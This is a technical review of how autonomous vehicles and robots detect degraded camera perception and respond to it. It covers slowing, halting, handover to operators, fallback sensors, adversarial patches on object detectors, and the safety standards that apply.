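The software works in a loop of four steps. The monitoring step records sensor readings and the state of the equipment, and runs the behaviour oracle on every new camera image. The analysis step checks whether the goal model still holds with these values. If it doesn't, the software looks for a stored tactic, which consists of a condition for its use, a list of actions, and the condition that should hold afterwards. If several tactics fit, the software takes the one with the highest priority. The planning step translates the tactic's general actions into settings for the particular machine. The execution step applies them at a safe moment, so it would not halt the rover in the middle of a fast turn.

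A safety engineer can easily read and check such tactics, but the rover can respond only in ways its developers have stored.

### A dust cloud and a lens flare

In one of the article's scenarios, a rover crosses a construction site to record progress. As the rover approaches a worker, a departing dump truck raises a cloud of dust. The oracle predicts "degraded" from the dusty images, and the software applies the matching tactic, which lowers the maximum speed and raises the minimum obstacle distance in the rover's path planner. When the dust settles, the oracle predicts "little impact" and the software restores both settings.

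In another scenario, sunlight reflected off a parked vehicle's windscreen blinds the cameras. The oracle predicts "compromised", and the software sets the maximum speed to zero. The rover returns to its original settings once the flare disappears, for example when a cloud covers the sun.

This halt could last a long time, because the flare depends on the positions of the sun, the windscreen and the camera. While the rover is halted, only the sun moves, by one degree every four minutes. It might be better to reverse a metre over ground the rover has just crossed, provided the laser scanner shows nobody behind it.

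Both responses also need working brakes, so the goal model includes requirements for tyre pressure and friction. In a third scenario, both readings deviate slightly from their ideal values. Under strict requirements, the braking goal fails and the software might call a human supervisor. With the graded requirements of the RELAX language, tyre pressure scores 0.95 and friction 0.799. The braking goal needs both, so it takes the lower score. That score is above the limit of 0.5, so the rover carries on. At that limit, friction could be an eighth below its ideal value. If the rover's deceleration fell in the same proportion, its braking distance would grow by about a seventh.

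Langford and colleagues demonstrate these scenarios but report no statistical trial of safety. They do not give the number of runs, collisions or needless halts, so their work shows that the mechanism can operate but not how much danger it removes. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, which discusses systems that monitor human operators, points out that a good forecast of risk does not establish what an intervention will achieve. It recommends comparing the intervention with fixed automation, deliberate restraint and other plausible policies.

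The most important comparison for the rover would be with one that always drives slowly. That rover would probably also have fewer and milder collisions, without any oracle, so MoDALAS would have to match its safety while finishing the work sooner. Evidence for the system's responses is also limited for road vehicles. Among the 65 studies in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, direct evidence was strongest for single perception components under controlled degradation. Support for restricting a vehicle's operation or bringing it to a minimum-risk stop came mainly from partial experiments and safety arguments.

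### Why slowing down can be enough

A vehicle is safe from a stationary obstacle if it can stop within the distance at which it detects the obstacle. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is speed, t the time before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The following figures are illustrative, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s²:

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
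|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 7 m/s (25 km/h) | 7 m | 4.9 m | 11.9 m |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 5 m | 2.5 m | 7.5 m |

Suppose dust reduces the detector's range for pedestrians to 12 metres. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 10 metres before it begins to brake and hits the pedestrian at almost 9 m/s. At 5 m/s, it stops 4.5 metres short of the pedestrian, so the detector could miss the pedestrian for another 0.9 seconds, or 18 frames at 20 frames per second, and the vehicle would still stop in time. On a slippery surface that halves the deceleration, the stopping distance at 5 m/s rises to 10 metres, which leaves a margin of 2 metres.

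Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from 10 to 5 m/s takes 2.5 seconds and almost 19 metres, and the vehicle also covers some distance before the monitor triggers braking. For most of this time, it cannot stop within the 12 metres it can see. A vehicle that enters a dense cloud at full speed therefore needs to brake harder, or to detect the cloud before entering it.

The argument works only if the dust shortens the detector's range without affecting detection at close range. Imagine two conditions that each reduce recall by 8 percentage points. In one, all the additional misses are people more than 12 metres away, and a lower speed solves the problem. In the other, the detector also misses people 5 metres ahead, and a lower speed only gives it more frames to find them and makes a collision less severe. Both conditions count as "degraded" in the MoDALAS scheme, so developers should measure recall by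 distance before they set the speed for that level.

Keeping a larger distance from objects has a similar limit, because the rover cannot keep away from a worker it has not detected. However, its software also combines stereo vision and laser readings into a three-dimensional map of points, so a worker the detector misses may still appear as an unidentified obstacle. Thick dust could hide the worker from those sensors too.

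### When stopping is the greater danger

Engineers call the attempt to bring a failing automated vehicle to a safer state a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the state it aims for a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this condition has the least risk in the current situation but is not necessarily safe. They collected nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including sensor faults, flash ice, local fog banks and passenger behaviour. They report from earlier research that whether the result is acceptable depends on how often the vehicle has to perform the manoeuvre, how risky its final position is, and how reliably somebody can resolve the situation.

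Much of the risk of stopping comes from other traffic. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists fourteen actual and two simulated rear-end collisions involving Waymo's automated cars. In all but one, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Eight of the actual collisions happened while the Waymo car was stopped or slowing gradually for traffic signals or other traffic, and six of these had an impact speed below 6 miles per hour. Other drivers expect cars to stop in these places. A car that stops for no visible reason on a fast road gives the driver behind less warning, and the impact is likely to be harder.

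Stopping beside the lane is usually better than stopping in it. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compares the two manoeuvres after a fault. Braking in the lane opened a larger gap in the traffic, and the remaining vehicles took longer to close it. Stopping time and distance depended mainly on how hard the faulty vehicle could brake, because moving sideways took less time than braking. The comparison measures disruption to traffic, not how many collisions either manoeuvre would prevent.

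To leave the lane, however, the vehicle must know that the space beside it is free. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it ends safely. This is a serious problem for a vehicle with a compromised detector, because leaving the lane requires the ability that has failed. Unless radar or a laser scanner can check the shoulder, the vehicle may hit a stranded motorist there while trying to avoid a collision in its lane.

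At the "degraded" level, a car can leave the motorway or stay close to places where it could stop while its detector still works reasonably well. If conditions then get worse, it will need only a shorter and simpler manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin describe related proposals in which a vehicle with reduced abilities continues within a restricted operational design domain, for example at lower speed in freezing conditions. Continuing under such a restriction is better than stopping if the remaining drive is less dangerous than standing still. With invented figures, a slow drive to the next exit with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious collision is preferable to ten minutes stopped in a live lane with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

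The safe reaction in flight has to be a movement. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes Auto-GCAS, an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's position, speed and orientation with the surrounding terrain. If a collision is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. Auto-GCAS works without a camera-based detector. A drone with rotors can hover for a while, but its battery is limited, so it must eventually find somewhere to land.

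### Handing over to a person

The rover restores its settings as soon as the oracle predicts "little impact", but according to Kröger and Brettin, the standard ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before a road vehicle resumes driving after such a stop. A person can notice things that the oracle cannot detect, such as a passenger who has got out. A person can also help if the condition does not pass. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* points out that a contaminated lens and a difficult scene can produce the same low confidence but need different responses. A dust cloud clears if the vehicle waits, but mud stays on the lens until somebody cleans it. A halted vehicle should therefore call for help if its detector has not recovered within a set time.

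The person is usually a remote operator in a control centre. According to Kröger and Brettin, this operator has to understand the situation inside and around the vehicle, find out whether the cause of the stop has gone, and plan a way back into traffic or off the road. The operator may be supervising several vehicles and may have had nothing to do for hours before the call. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes rather likely under these conditions, although they expect fewer as operators gain experience. They still conclude that outside help is indispensable, at least while such vehicles are new on the roads.

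All this takes time, so a handover cannot be the immediate response to a sudden failure. If an operator needed 10 seconds to understand the scene, a car at 10 m/s would travel 100 metres before they could act. The car must first slow down or stop by itself. The operator also depends on the vehicle's radio link, and Kröger and Brettin's list of reasons to stop includes the loss of this link. If the operator sees the road only through the car's own cameras, dust that hides a pedestrian from the detector may also hide the pedestrian from the operator.

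### Keeping several ways out open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the delay with AESOP, a system that splits the decision into a fast check and a slow judgement. The fast check turns each observation into a vector and flags an anomaly if that vector is too far from its nearest neighbour among those from earlier successful operation. It runs 20 times per second on a small onboard computer.

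A large language model then assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous. It receives a description of the scene and selects either continuing or one of several prepared responses, such as landing in a field because debris is burning on the landing pad. A cloud query to GPT-4 for this assessment took 357 times as long as the fast check.

The planner therefore allows only movements that keep every option available until the language model answers. Suppose that a drone flies at 5 m/s and the model needs at most 1.5 seconds. The drone will travel up to 7.5 metres before the answer arrives, so the planner looks for a path that lets it still reach either the landing pad or the field after that distance. The planner rejects a fast approach that would overshoot the field, even if it is the quickest way to the pad.

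The method applies equally to a car whose detector has just become degraded. The car could choose its speed and lane so that it can still reach the next lay-by until the monitor has processed enough frames to decide. Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on simulated and real quadrotors and on simulated recreations of real failures of automated cars.

The guarantee holds only if the system knows its own position and speed and the developers have specified the recovery areas in advance. It ensures that the drone can reach the field and remain there without breaking its limits, but a sensor still has to check whether a person is standing in the field.

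### A more cautious detector in poor images

Developers can change how the vehicle perceives its surroundings instead of how it drives. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) lower the detector's confidence threshold when the image is poor. They accept the extra false alarms because another sensor can check them, whereas a missed pedestrian produces no detection to check.

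Their monitor measures twelve image properties, including brightness, contrast and sharpness. A normalising flow, trained on the detector's training images, converts them into a value L, which is high if the combination was common in training. The threshold is

c = ½ tanh(0.15(L − 33)) + ½

with an upper limit of 0.7. An image with L at 33 gets a threshold of 0.5, and one with L at 23 gets a threshold of about 0.05. Above roughly 36, the threshold stays at 0.7. The researchers trained two detectors to find pedestrians in BDD100K and compared the adjusted threshold with a fixed one of 0.7. The figures are averages per frame:

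| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 42.8% | 47.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| DETR | 60.5% | 62.7% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

For YOLO, recall improved in 377 images, while precision fell in only 25 and rose in 2. But the detector still misses more than half of the pedestrians in an average frame, so the vehicle would have to slow down as well.

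It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from judging image quality. Kees and colleagues set the midpoint of 33 near the median for the training images, so about half of ordinary images get a threshold of 0.5 or less. A fixed threshold of 0.5 might have achieved some of the gain, as a single lower threshold did in the tests of DOBI.

The method also fails in the worst images. As the threshold approaches zero, the detector always reports a pedestrian in front of the car, and Kees and colleagues acknowledge that the car would then never drive. Adjusting the threshold therefore suits a degraded detector, but a compromised one still needs a different response.

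### Switching to rules

A vehicle can also switch to a second perception system that works on a different principle, as *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Normally, several learned models process camera and laser data, and a monitor compares their results within a zone around the car that grows with the car's speed. The system ignores a model that disagrees too much with the majority. If a separate monitor finds an anomaly in the camera image, the system switches to a rule-based program that groups the laser points into clusters and compares them with simple shapes. It classifies a box of the right size as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.

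The researchers tested both monitors with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they attached a poster of a car to a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the laser model did not classify it as a vehicle. One monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay in the car's path in a posture absent from the training data. The anomaly monitor raised an alarm, and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the model with this scene, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer reported an anomaly.

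These tests provide little evidence about the proposed fallback. Both ended in an emergency stop, and Aslam and colleagues state that they have not yet validated the switch to the rule-based program. The comparison also used only two models, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to show which one was wrong, and stopping was the sensible choice.

The rules could also miss the person on the ground, because somebody lying down does not look like an upright cylinder. A more cautious rule would treat every large enough cluster as an obstacle, whatever its shape, but the car would then also brake for the box with the poster and possibly for a bush. Dust and fog can also reduce a laser scanner's range or cause false reflections.

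### Correcting the detector's estimates

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) leaves the detector running and adjusts the numbers that the vehicle's controller receives. In the paper's simulation, a car follows another car while keeping to its lane. It uses a YOLO detector, a lane-finding network and a depth camera to estimate its distance from the car ahead and its position in the lane.

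Before the tests, the researchers drove in the simulator for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and collected about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values. They used these to train a network that returns a range of possible true values for each estimate. During a drive, the software passes the most dangerous value in this range to the controller. For instance, if the estimated distance is 20 metres and the range is 14 to 22 metres, the controller uses 14 metres. If the range always contains the true value, and the controller is safe when it has perfect information, the car will provably stay safe.

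Miao and colleagues combined three road layouts, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. With true values from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. With the learned estimates, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and it left its lane or hit the car ahead in all 45 scenarios with rain and fog. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45, or 73%. Those 33 runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with the true values, so the car did not stay safe by driving much more slowly.

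The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to ranges that did not contain the true value. On test data, the ranges contained it 91.2% of the time. The controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although all three faced the same roads and weather.

This is the best quantitative result among the three designs that change perception, because the evaluation counted unsafe drives and not just better detections. But the task is much narrower than ordinary driving, since there is always a car ahead and the software only has to correct that car's estimated position. If the detector missed a pedestrian on an open street, there would be no estimate to correct.

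### What each response needs

Every response relies on some part of the vehicle, or on somebody outside it, after the detector has become unreliable:

| Response | What must still work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down (Langford and colleagues) | Prediction of the level, detection at close range, brakes | Demonstrated scenario |
| Halt (Langford and colleagues) | Prediction of the level, brakes, a place where standing is safe | Demonstrated scenario |
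| Call an operator (Kröger and Brettin) | Radio link, usable images, an attentive person | Analysis of rules and possible situations |
| Keep recovery routes open (Sinha and colleagues) | Position and speed estimates, free recovery areas | Simulated and real quadrotors, simulated cars |
| Lower the threshold (Kees and colleagues) | At least a weak detection of each pedestrian | BDD100K images |
| Switch to rules (Aslam and colleagues) | Laser scanner, objects of the expected shape | Monitors tested in a car park, switch not validated |
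| Correct the estimates (Miao and colleagues) | A detection to correct, errors like those in training | 54 simulated scenarios |

Developers have to check that the fallback's needs are still met under the condition that caused the problem. A laser scanner is a good fallback for a camera at night, because it supplies its own light, but it is a doubtful one in thick dust. A fallback program may also stall if it shares a processor with the detector and the detector's software stalls. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes designs that avoid this by running the monitor and the emergency controller on a separate small processor.

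The choice of response affects which hardware a vehicle needs. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that designers should decide for each fault whether the vehicle must continue in a degraded mode or only reach a safe stop, because each option requires different parts to keep working. They also check each direction around the vehicle separately, because a car that must stop on the right-hand shoulder needs a working sensor on that side, and good front sensors cannot replace it. They have applied the method only to a hypothetical vehicle, so it is still only a way of organising the decision.

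## Does monitoring work against unforeseen conditions and deliberate attacks?

All of these responses begin with an alarm from the monitor. A behaviour oracle can recognise a dust cloud if its developers simulated dust, but smoke is harder to recognise if they did not simulate it. An input designed to deceive the detector is harder still, because an attacker can search for weaknesses that bad weather exposes only by chance.

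### Why training on rain does not cover snow

Enki is a tool that finds difficult conditions so that developers can retrain the detector on them. Langford explains that Enki cannot explore the effects of snow unless the developers supply a program that draws snow, but it can find harmful combinations of conditions it can already draw. Enlil needs the same kind of simulation, so its behaviour oracles have the same limit.

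An oracle trained on rain also cannot report that the weather is unfamiliar. It describes every image, even one of smoke, by the angle, density and intensity of the rain, and derives the level from these three numbers. Because smoke has no streaks, the oracle might estimate a low density and predict "little impact" while the smoke hides people. Adding separate oracles for dust and flare does not solve the problem, since each can return only its own levels, not "unknown".

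The prediction may still be right by luck, because different kinds of weather can have similar effects on an image. Earlier tests that left conditions out of training showed that a monitor can be too lenient or too strict in a condition it was not trained on. The Fraunhofer group's image-damage monitor was hardly better than guessing on light snow until its training included synthetic weather. The graded version of SafeML, calibrated on fog and frost, rejected too many good batches of blurred traffic signs.

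Simulated rain may also differ from real rain. Langford suggests using the simulation to decide what to photograph. For example, developers could place real water drops on the lens in the sizes and positions that caused the most trouble in simulation. To add snow to clear photographs, developers can write a program that draws it or train a network to add it, but training the network requires a large collection of real snowy images. Developers can't do either for a condition that nobody has thought of.

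### What a distance score can add

A distance score needs no examples of a new condition, so it can respond to smoke even if nobody simulated smoke. When the score is used with an oracle, its reference set should be the oracle's training images, including those with simulated weather. If the reference set contained only the detector's clear-weather images, heavy dust would count as unfamiliar even though the oracle can assess it.

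With the right reference set, a large distance means that the oracle's prediction has no support, so the vehicle can disregard a prediction of "little impact". However, the vehicle can't use the distance to estimate the actual level of impact, because nobody has measured the detector's recall in smoke.

Some unforeseen failures produce data that look normal. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* uses "unknown unknown" for a situation that was absent from development and comes from a change in the system's behavior that does not shift the distribution of its data. A worn brake might be an example, if speed and brake pressure readings stay in their usual ranges but the vehicle slows less for the same pressure. The paper argues that methods based on distribution shift are poorly suited to such cases, and that most public test sets do not represent them. It introduces eight benchmarks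 that keep unknown unknowns out of the training data. The benchmarks consist of time series, not camera images, so they do not test monitors for object detectors.

A frozen camera would cause a comparable problem for a detector. The camera keeps sending the same sharp picture of an empty road, even after a pedestrian has stepped out. Nothing in that picture would trigger an alarm from a monitor that assesses one image at a time.

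### When the detector and the monitor fail together

The frozen picture defeats both components because both depend on it. The probability that a danger gets past them is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the detector has missed)

If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians and the monitor independently overlooks 10% of those misses, 1% of pedestrians get past both. If the monitor overlooks 70% of the misses because the same things make both fail, 7% do. A monitor's average error rate therefore matters less than its error rate when the detector fails.

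Developers can reduce this overlap by giving the monitor other evidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that redundancy, knowledge of the physical world and consistency over time can also help check programs without any learned part. These checks do not depend on the detector's training, although a second learned model has its own training limits.

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes such a check for automated parking. Its monitor, FuzzOD, compares the detector's boxes with depth and motion estimates from a separate network. An animal stands out from the ground behind it in these estimates even if the detector has no class for animals. In simulation, the detector usually failed to recognise animals, but FuzzOD raised the risk level and another component stopped the car. The paper gives no success rate.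 Stopping is an easy choice in this setting because the car drives at no more than 2.8 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s², so it stops within about 0.6 metres once the brakes act.

They also use the alarms to collect images of animals and retrain the detector. The next version may then recognise animals, so they would no longer be unforeseen objects.

### How independent is a second look at the same image?

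*FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a successor to FuzzOD, makes it possible to measure the overlap. It estimates a distance for every pixel of the camera image and takes the inverse, so the same step in depth stands out 16 times as strongly at 5 metres as at 20. It then subtracts the average view of the road, traces the remaining edges and draws boxes around the shapes. Each box should match one of the detector's in position and distance. If the detector puts an object at 12 metres and the depth map puts it at 10, the relative gap is 0.2. An object without a matching detection gets the worst score.

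Liao and colleagues tested the depth check on driving scenes from nuScenes, with artificial rain, snow and noise in some of them. These percentages follow from their counts:

| Condition | Objects the detector missed | Depth check found, among objects the detector found | Depth check found, among objects the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 75% | 30% |
| Rare objects | 57% | 68% | 42% |
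| Rain | 60% | 65% | 41% |
| Noise | 79% | 58% | 47% |
| Snow | 77% | 36% | 35% |
| Night | 38% | 19% | 30% |

If the two methods failed independently, the last two columns would be the same. In ordinary scenes they differ widely, perhaps because small or half-hidden objects are difficult for both methods. In snow they are almost equal, so the depth check provides independent but weak evidence there, and both methods miss half of all objects. At night the depth check finds few objects of any kind.

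Fuzzy rules convert the mismatches into a risk between 0 and 1, and the car slows down if the risk exceeds 0.5. In simulated parking scenes with poor light, bad weather and unfamiliar objects, including a cow, the monitor prevented more than 80% of collisions. Liao and colleagues do not say how often it slowed the car needlessly. They tuned the rules on scenes from all six conditions in the table, so the nuScenes results do not show how well the rules would work in a condition they were not tuned on.

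The rules also average over all the objects the depth check finds in a frame. If the detector misses one pedestrian but places four parked cars perfectly, the average distance gap is only 0.2. Using the worst mismatch near the car's path would be safer, though it would probably cause more false alarms.

### A height rule for laser data

A monitor can also check only whether something is in the way, without identifying it. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) does this with a laser scanner. Starting from the lowest laser beam, the program follows the ground outwards as long as the slope between neighbouring points stays within 5 degrees. A steeper rise indicates an obstacle. The program ignores points high enough for the car to pass underneath, such as those on a bridge.

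Two learned filters help with unclear points. They can add points to the obstacle map but cannot remove any that the height rule has clearly identified as obstacles. An error in the filters can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot hide an obstacle that the rule has clearly identified.

Buerkle and colleagues compared the monitor with PointPillars, a learned laser detector, on 3,046 objects in the area where a collision was possible:

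| System | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| Height rule alone | 15 | 41 |
| Height rule, more sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Height rule with learned filters | 4 | 59 |
| Full monitor with PointPillars at 0.5 | 4 | 62 |

The four remaining objects were vehicles largely hidden behind other vehicles that the monitor did detect. At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars missed a cyclist in plain view. The height rule's own result is the most relevant to unforeseen objects, because the rule needs no training examples. The learned filters and PointPillars had an easier test, because their training and test frames came from the same drives.

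These results are much better than those of the depth check, but the laser monitor only has to mark some part of an object as occupied space, while the depth check has to match the object's position and distance in the image. The laser monitor and PointPillars also use the same sensor, so a blocked scanner would disable both. Spray behind a car on a wet road caused a false alarm, and smoke or heavy snow might cause many more. Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other types of sensor.

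The 2026 dependability cage compares a camera model with a laser model, so one blocked sensor does not disable both. The 2025 fuzzy monitor by Salvi and colleagues uses measurements from the camera image along with labels for the weather and road type, neither of which gives a second view of what is on the road.

### What an adversarial pattern does

Ferreira and colleagues define an adversarial input as a deliberate change to ordinary data that makes a model fail with high confidence. Their example is black lines painted on a road so that a car's network mistakes them for lane markings. An attacker can also concentrate the change in one visible area, called an adversarial patch. Schotschneider and colleagues cite successful patch attacks on object detectors, traffic sign recognition and steering.

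A simplified detector shows why such changes are so effective. Suppose its score for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum of the 225,280 pixels in a 640 by 352 greyscale frame, and every weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. If random noise changes each pixel by one brightness level, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.05. If every change lowers the score, it falls by 22.5, about 475 times as much, even though both altered images are equally far from the original in pixel distance. Real detectors are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in them too. Tests with random noise, such as those by Hashemi and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence of protection against attacks.

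### What run-time defences achieve

There is little published evidence that run-time monitors protect object detectors from attacks. Of the 16 monitoring methods that Schotschneider and colleagues compare in their 2025 survey, four are described as capturing adversarial inputs. Only one of these involves an object detector, and it works on traffic signs. Of the other three, two work on image classifiers and one on depth estimation and pixel labelling.

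One of the classifier methods calculates how much an image must change before the network classifies it differently. This margin was significantly smaller for attacked images than for correctly classified ones, but the tests used handwritten digits and small photographs from CIFAR-10. The other classifier method compares the network's output before and after altering the image, since the alteration may stop an attack from working. The method for depth and pixel labels checks whether the edges in the image, the depth map and the labelled areas agree. The survey describes it as robust against various attacks but gives no detection rate. The traffic sign method combines several monitors, including confidence scores and maps of the pixels that most influenced the output.

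Ferreira and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, and recommend specialized monitors instead. Comparing sensors is promising, because a printed pattern that changes a camera model's output need not change the shape that a laser scanner measures. The two models in the dependability cage gave different results in this way for the poster of a car, but that was one test with an ordinary picture, not a pattern designed to defeat both models.

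### Attackers who know about the monitor

Many tests of such defences use patterns designed to make the monitored network fail but not to avoid an alarm. The monitor may therefore respond to side effects that other patterns would not have. Suppose it catches 98 of 100 such patterns. If these were random faults, the remaining risk would be 2%. But an attacker who knows about the monitor can search for patterns that defeat both the network and the monitor, and needs only one. The 98% detection rate is almost no guide to how difficult that search would be.

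An attacker can also reuse a pattern that works on one car, since it may work on every car with the same detector and monitor. A fair test gives the attacking team full knowledge of the monitor and measures how often the team succeeds within a stated amount of effort. The survey does not separate results of such tests from those where the attackers were unaware of the monitor. Developers should not count a monitor's detection rate as protection against a deliberate attack until they have run a fair test on their own system.

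### How to respond to a suspected attack

The MoDALAS limits cannot help to choose the response, because they depend on an average. If a pattern hides one person out of 3,300, recall falls by only 0.03 percentage points, which counts as "little impact" even if the car is about to hit that person. The developers also cannot know beforehand which people or objects an attacker will hide.

The vehicle should therefore treat the detector as compromised. Driving more slowly, the response to "degraded", is too weak because it helps mainly by giving the detector more frames in which to find a person, and an adversarial pattern may work in all of them. In the safety analysis by Salvi and colleagues, the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 20%, a run of 14 would occur about once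 in six billion attempts, but an effective pattern could cause one every time.

Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to an object of an unknown class should not depend on a better estimate from the model. The same caution makes sense for an attack, so running the detector again is not enough. The vehicle needs data from radar or a laser scanner to keep clear of obstacles while it drives to a place where it can safely stop. If it has no such sensor, it has to stop sooner, despite the danger from traffic behind it.

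An automatic emergency stop would create another weakness, because an attacker could trigger the alarm to halt cars on a fast road. If another sensor shows that the road ahead is clear, the vehicle should slow down gradually and leave the traffic lane. It should not resume normal driving until a person has examined the recorded images, since the alarm may have stopped only because the pattern is out of view.

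## What do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Standards and regulators mainly call for a manufacturer to justify its claim that a system is safe, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If the argument relies on a run-time monitor, the manufacturer has to show that the monitor detects the hazardous states early enough, raises a tolerable number of false alarms, and triggers a safe reaction.

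Supporting claims about a monitor's error rates takes a lot of test evidence. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent hazardous episodes in a test, its developers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such episodes. To claim fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving at the same confidence, they need about 3,000 hours without one.

### Hazards without a fault

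ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned in this sense if all its parts work as intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as it stood in the draft standard. The developers write requirements, list the risks and judge the consequences of each. If a risk is unacceptable, they look for the conditions that trigger it, such as low sun on a wet road. They test the system in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the list of known scenarios. If too much risk remains, they modify the system and repeat the process. Adding a monitor is one possible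 modification, but it requires another round of analysis because a monitor brings its own risks, such as needless braking.

ISO 21448 covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver looking at a phone in fog, but it excludes deliberate attacks, such as adversarial patches.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing, the safety argument, and measures during operation, such as run-time monitoring. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before its members agree on a full standard.

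The European aviation regulator EASA is more explicit about monitoring. In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, from 2024, EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain and to have the system monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain. The system should check both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs, because a range check alone would miss unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

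None of these documents is law in itself. An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and EASA's guidance describes what the agency expects from applicants. China, however, has a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). It requires manufacturers to set up safety-assurance processes and sets performance requirements for the response to hazards. It applies only to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which drive the car themselves under certain conditions, and not to Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which need constant supervision.

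### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues note that standards such as ISO 21448 make only high-level demands, and leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to help with this. It is a method, with no legal force. It divides the work on a learned component into six stages, which together produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. A learned monitor is also a learned component, so developers can apply the same stages to it:

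| Stage | Work on the detector | Corresponding work on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which hazards the detector can contribute to | Decide which detector failures the monitor must catch |
| Requirements | Derive the detector's requirements from those of the vehicle | Set a miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a time limit |
| Data | Collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Include detector failures and rare conditions in each set |
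| Learning | Train the detector and check it on the internal test data | Train the monitor and choose its threshold |
| Verification | Test on data that had no influence on training | Test on drives that influenced neither component |
| Deployment | Test the whole system in its operational design domain | Provoke alarms and check the vehicle's reaction |

The requirements stage ties the monitor's time limit to the vehicle's speed and braking. For example, a car that travels at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop. If it can first detect a pedestrian from 40 metres away, it has 26 metres, or just under 1.9 seconds, before it must brake. At ten frames per second, that leaves 18 frames for the detector, the monitor and the brake system. A monitor that takes a second to produce a result uses more than half of them.

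### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, so Borg and colleagues built an example. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that uses a YOLO detector and runs in an industry-grade simulator. They applied all six stages of AMLAS to it and released the software and the complete safety case. They believe nobody outside the York group had applied the method so comprehensively before. The safety case was large even though they chose a minimal operational design domain.

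The argument combines careful design with a run-time check for OOD images. Borg and colleagues take their categories from an earlier review, which divides safety techniques for machine learning into safe design, greater robustness and run-time error detection. The OOD check is a form of run-time error detection, which the review also calls "safe fail".

It is not obvious what failing safely means for an emergency brake. The driver is still in control, so the system can refrain from braking when a run-time check flags a detection as unreliable, and the car is no worse off than one without the system. This prevents sudden stops for unfamiliar objects that the detector mistakes for people. But if the object is a person, perhaps in an unusual costume, the check removes the protection when it is needed. Developers should therefore measure the check's false-alarm rate on images of real pedestrians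 in the car's path, because an average over mostly empty roads would hide the dangerous cases.

Borg and colleagues learned that a simulator particularly limits the value of negative examples, which are images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only what somebody has modelled, so it may lack the statues, posters and coats on hooks found on real streets. A low rate of false braking in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform on a real street, and so are results from an OOD check tested only on unusual simulated objects.

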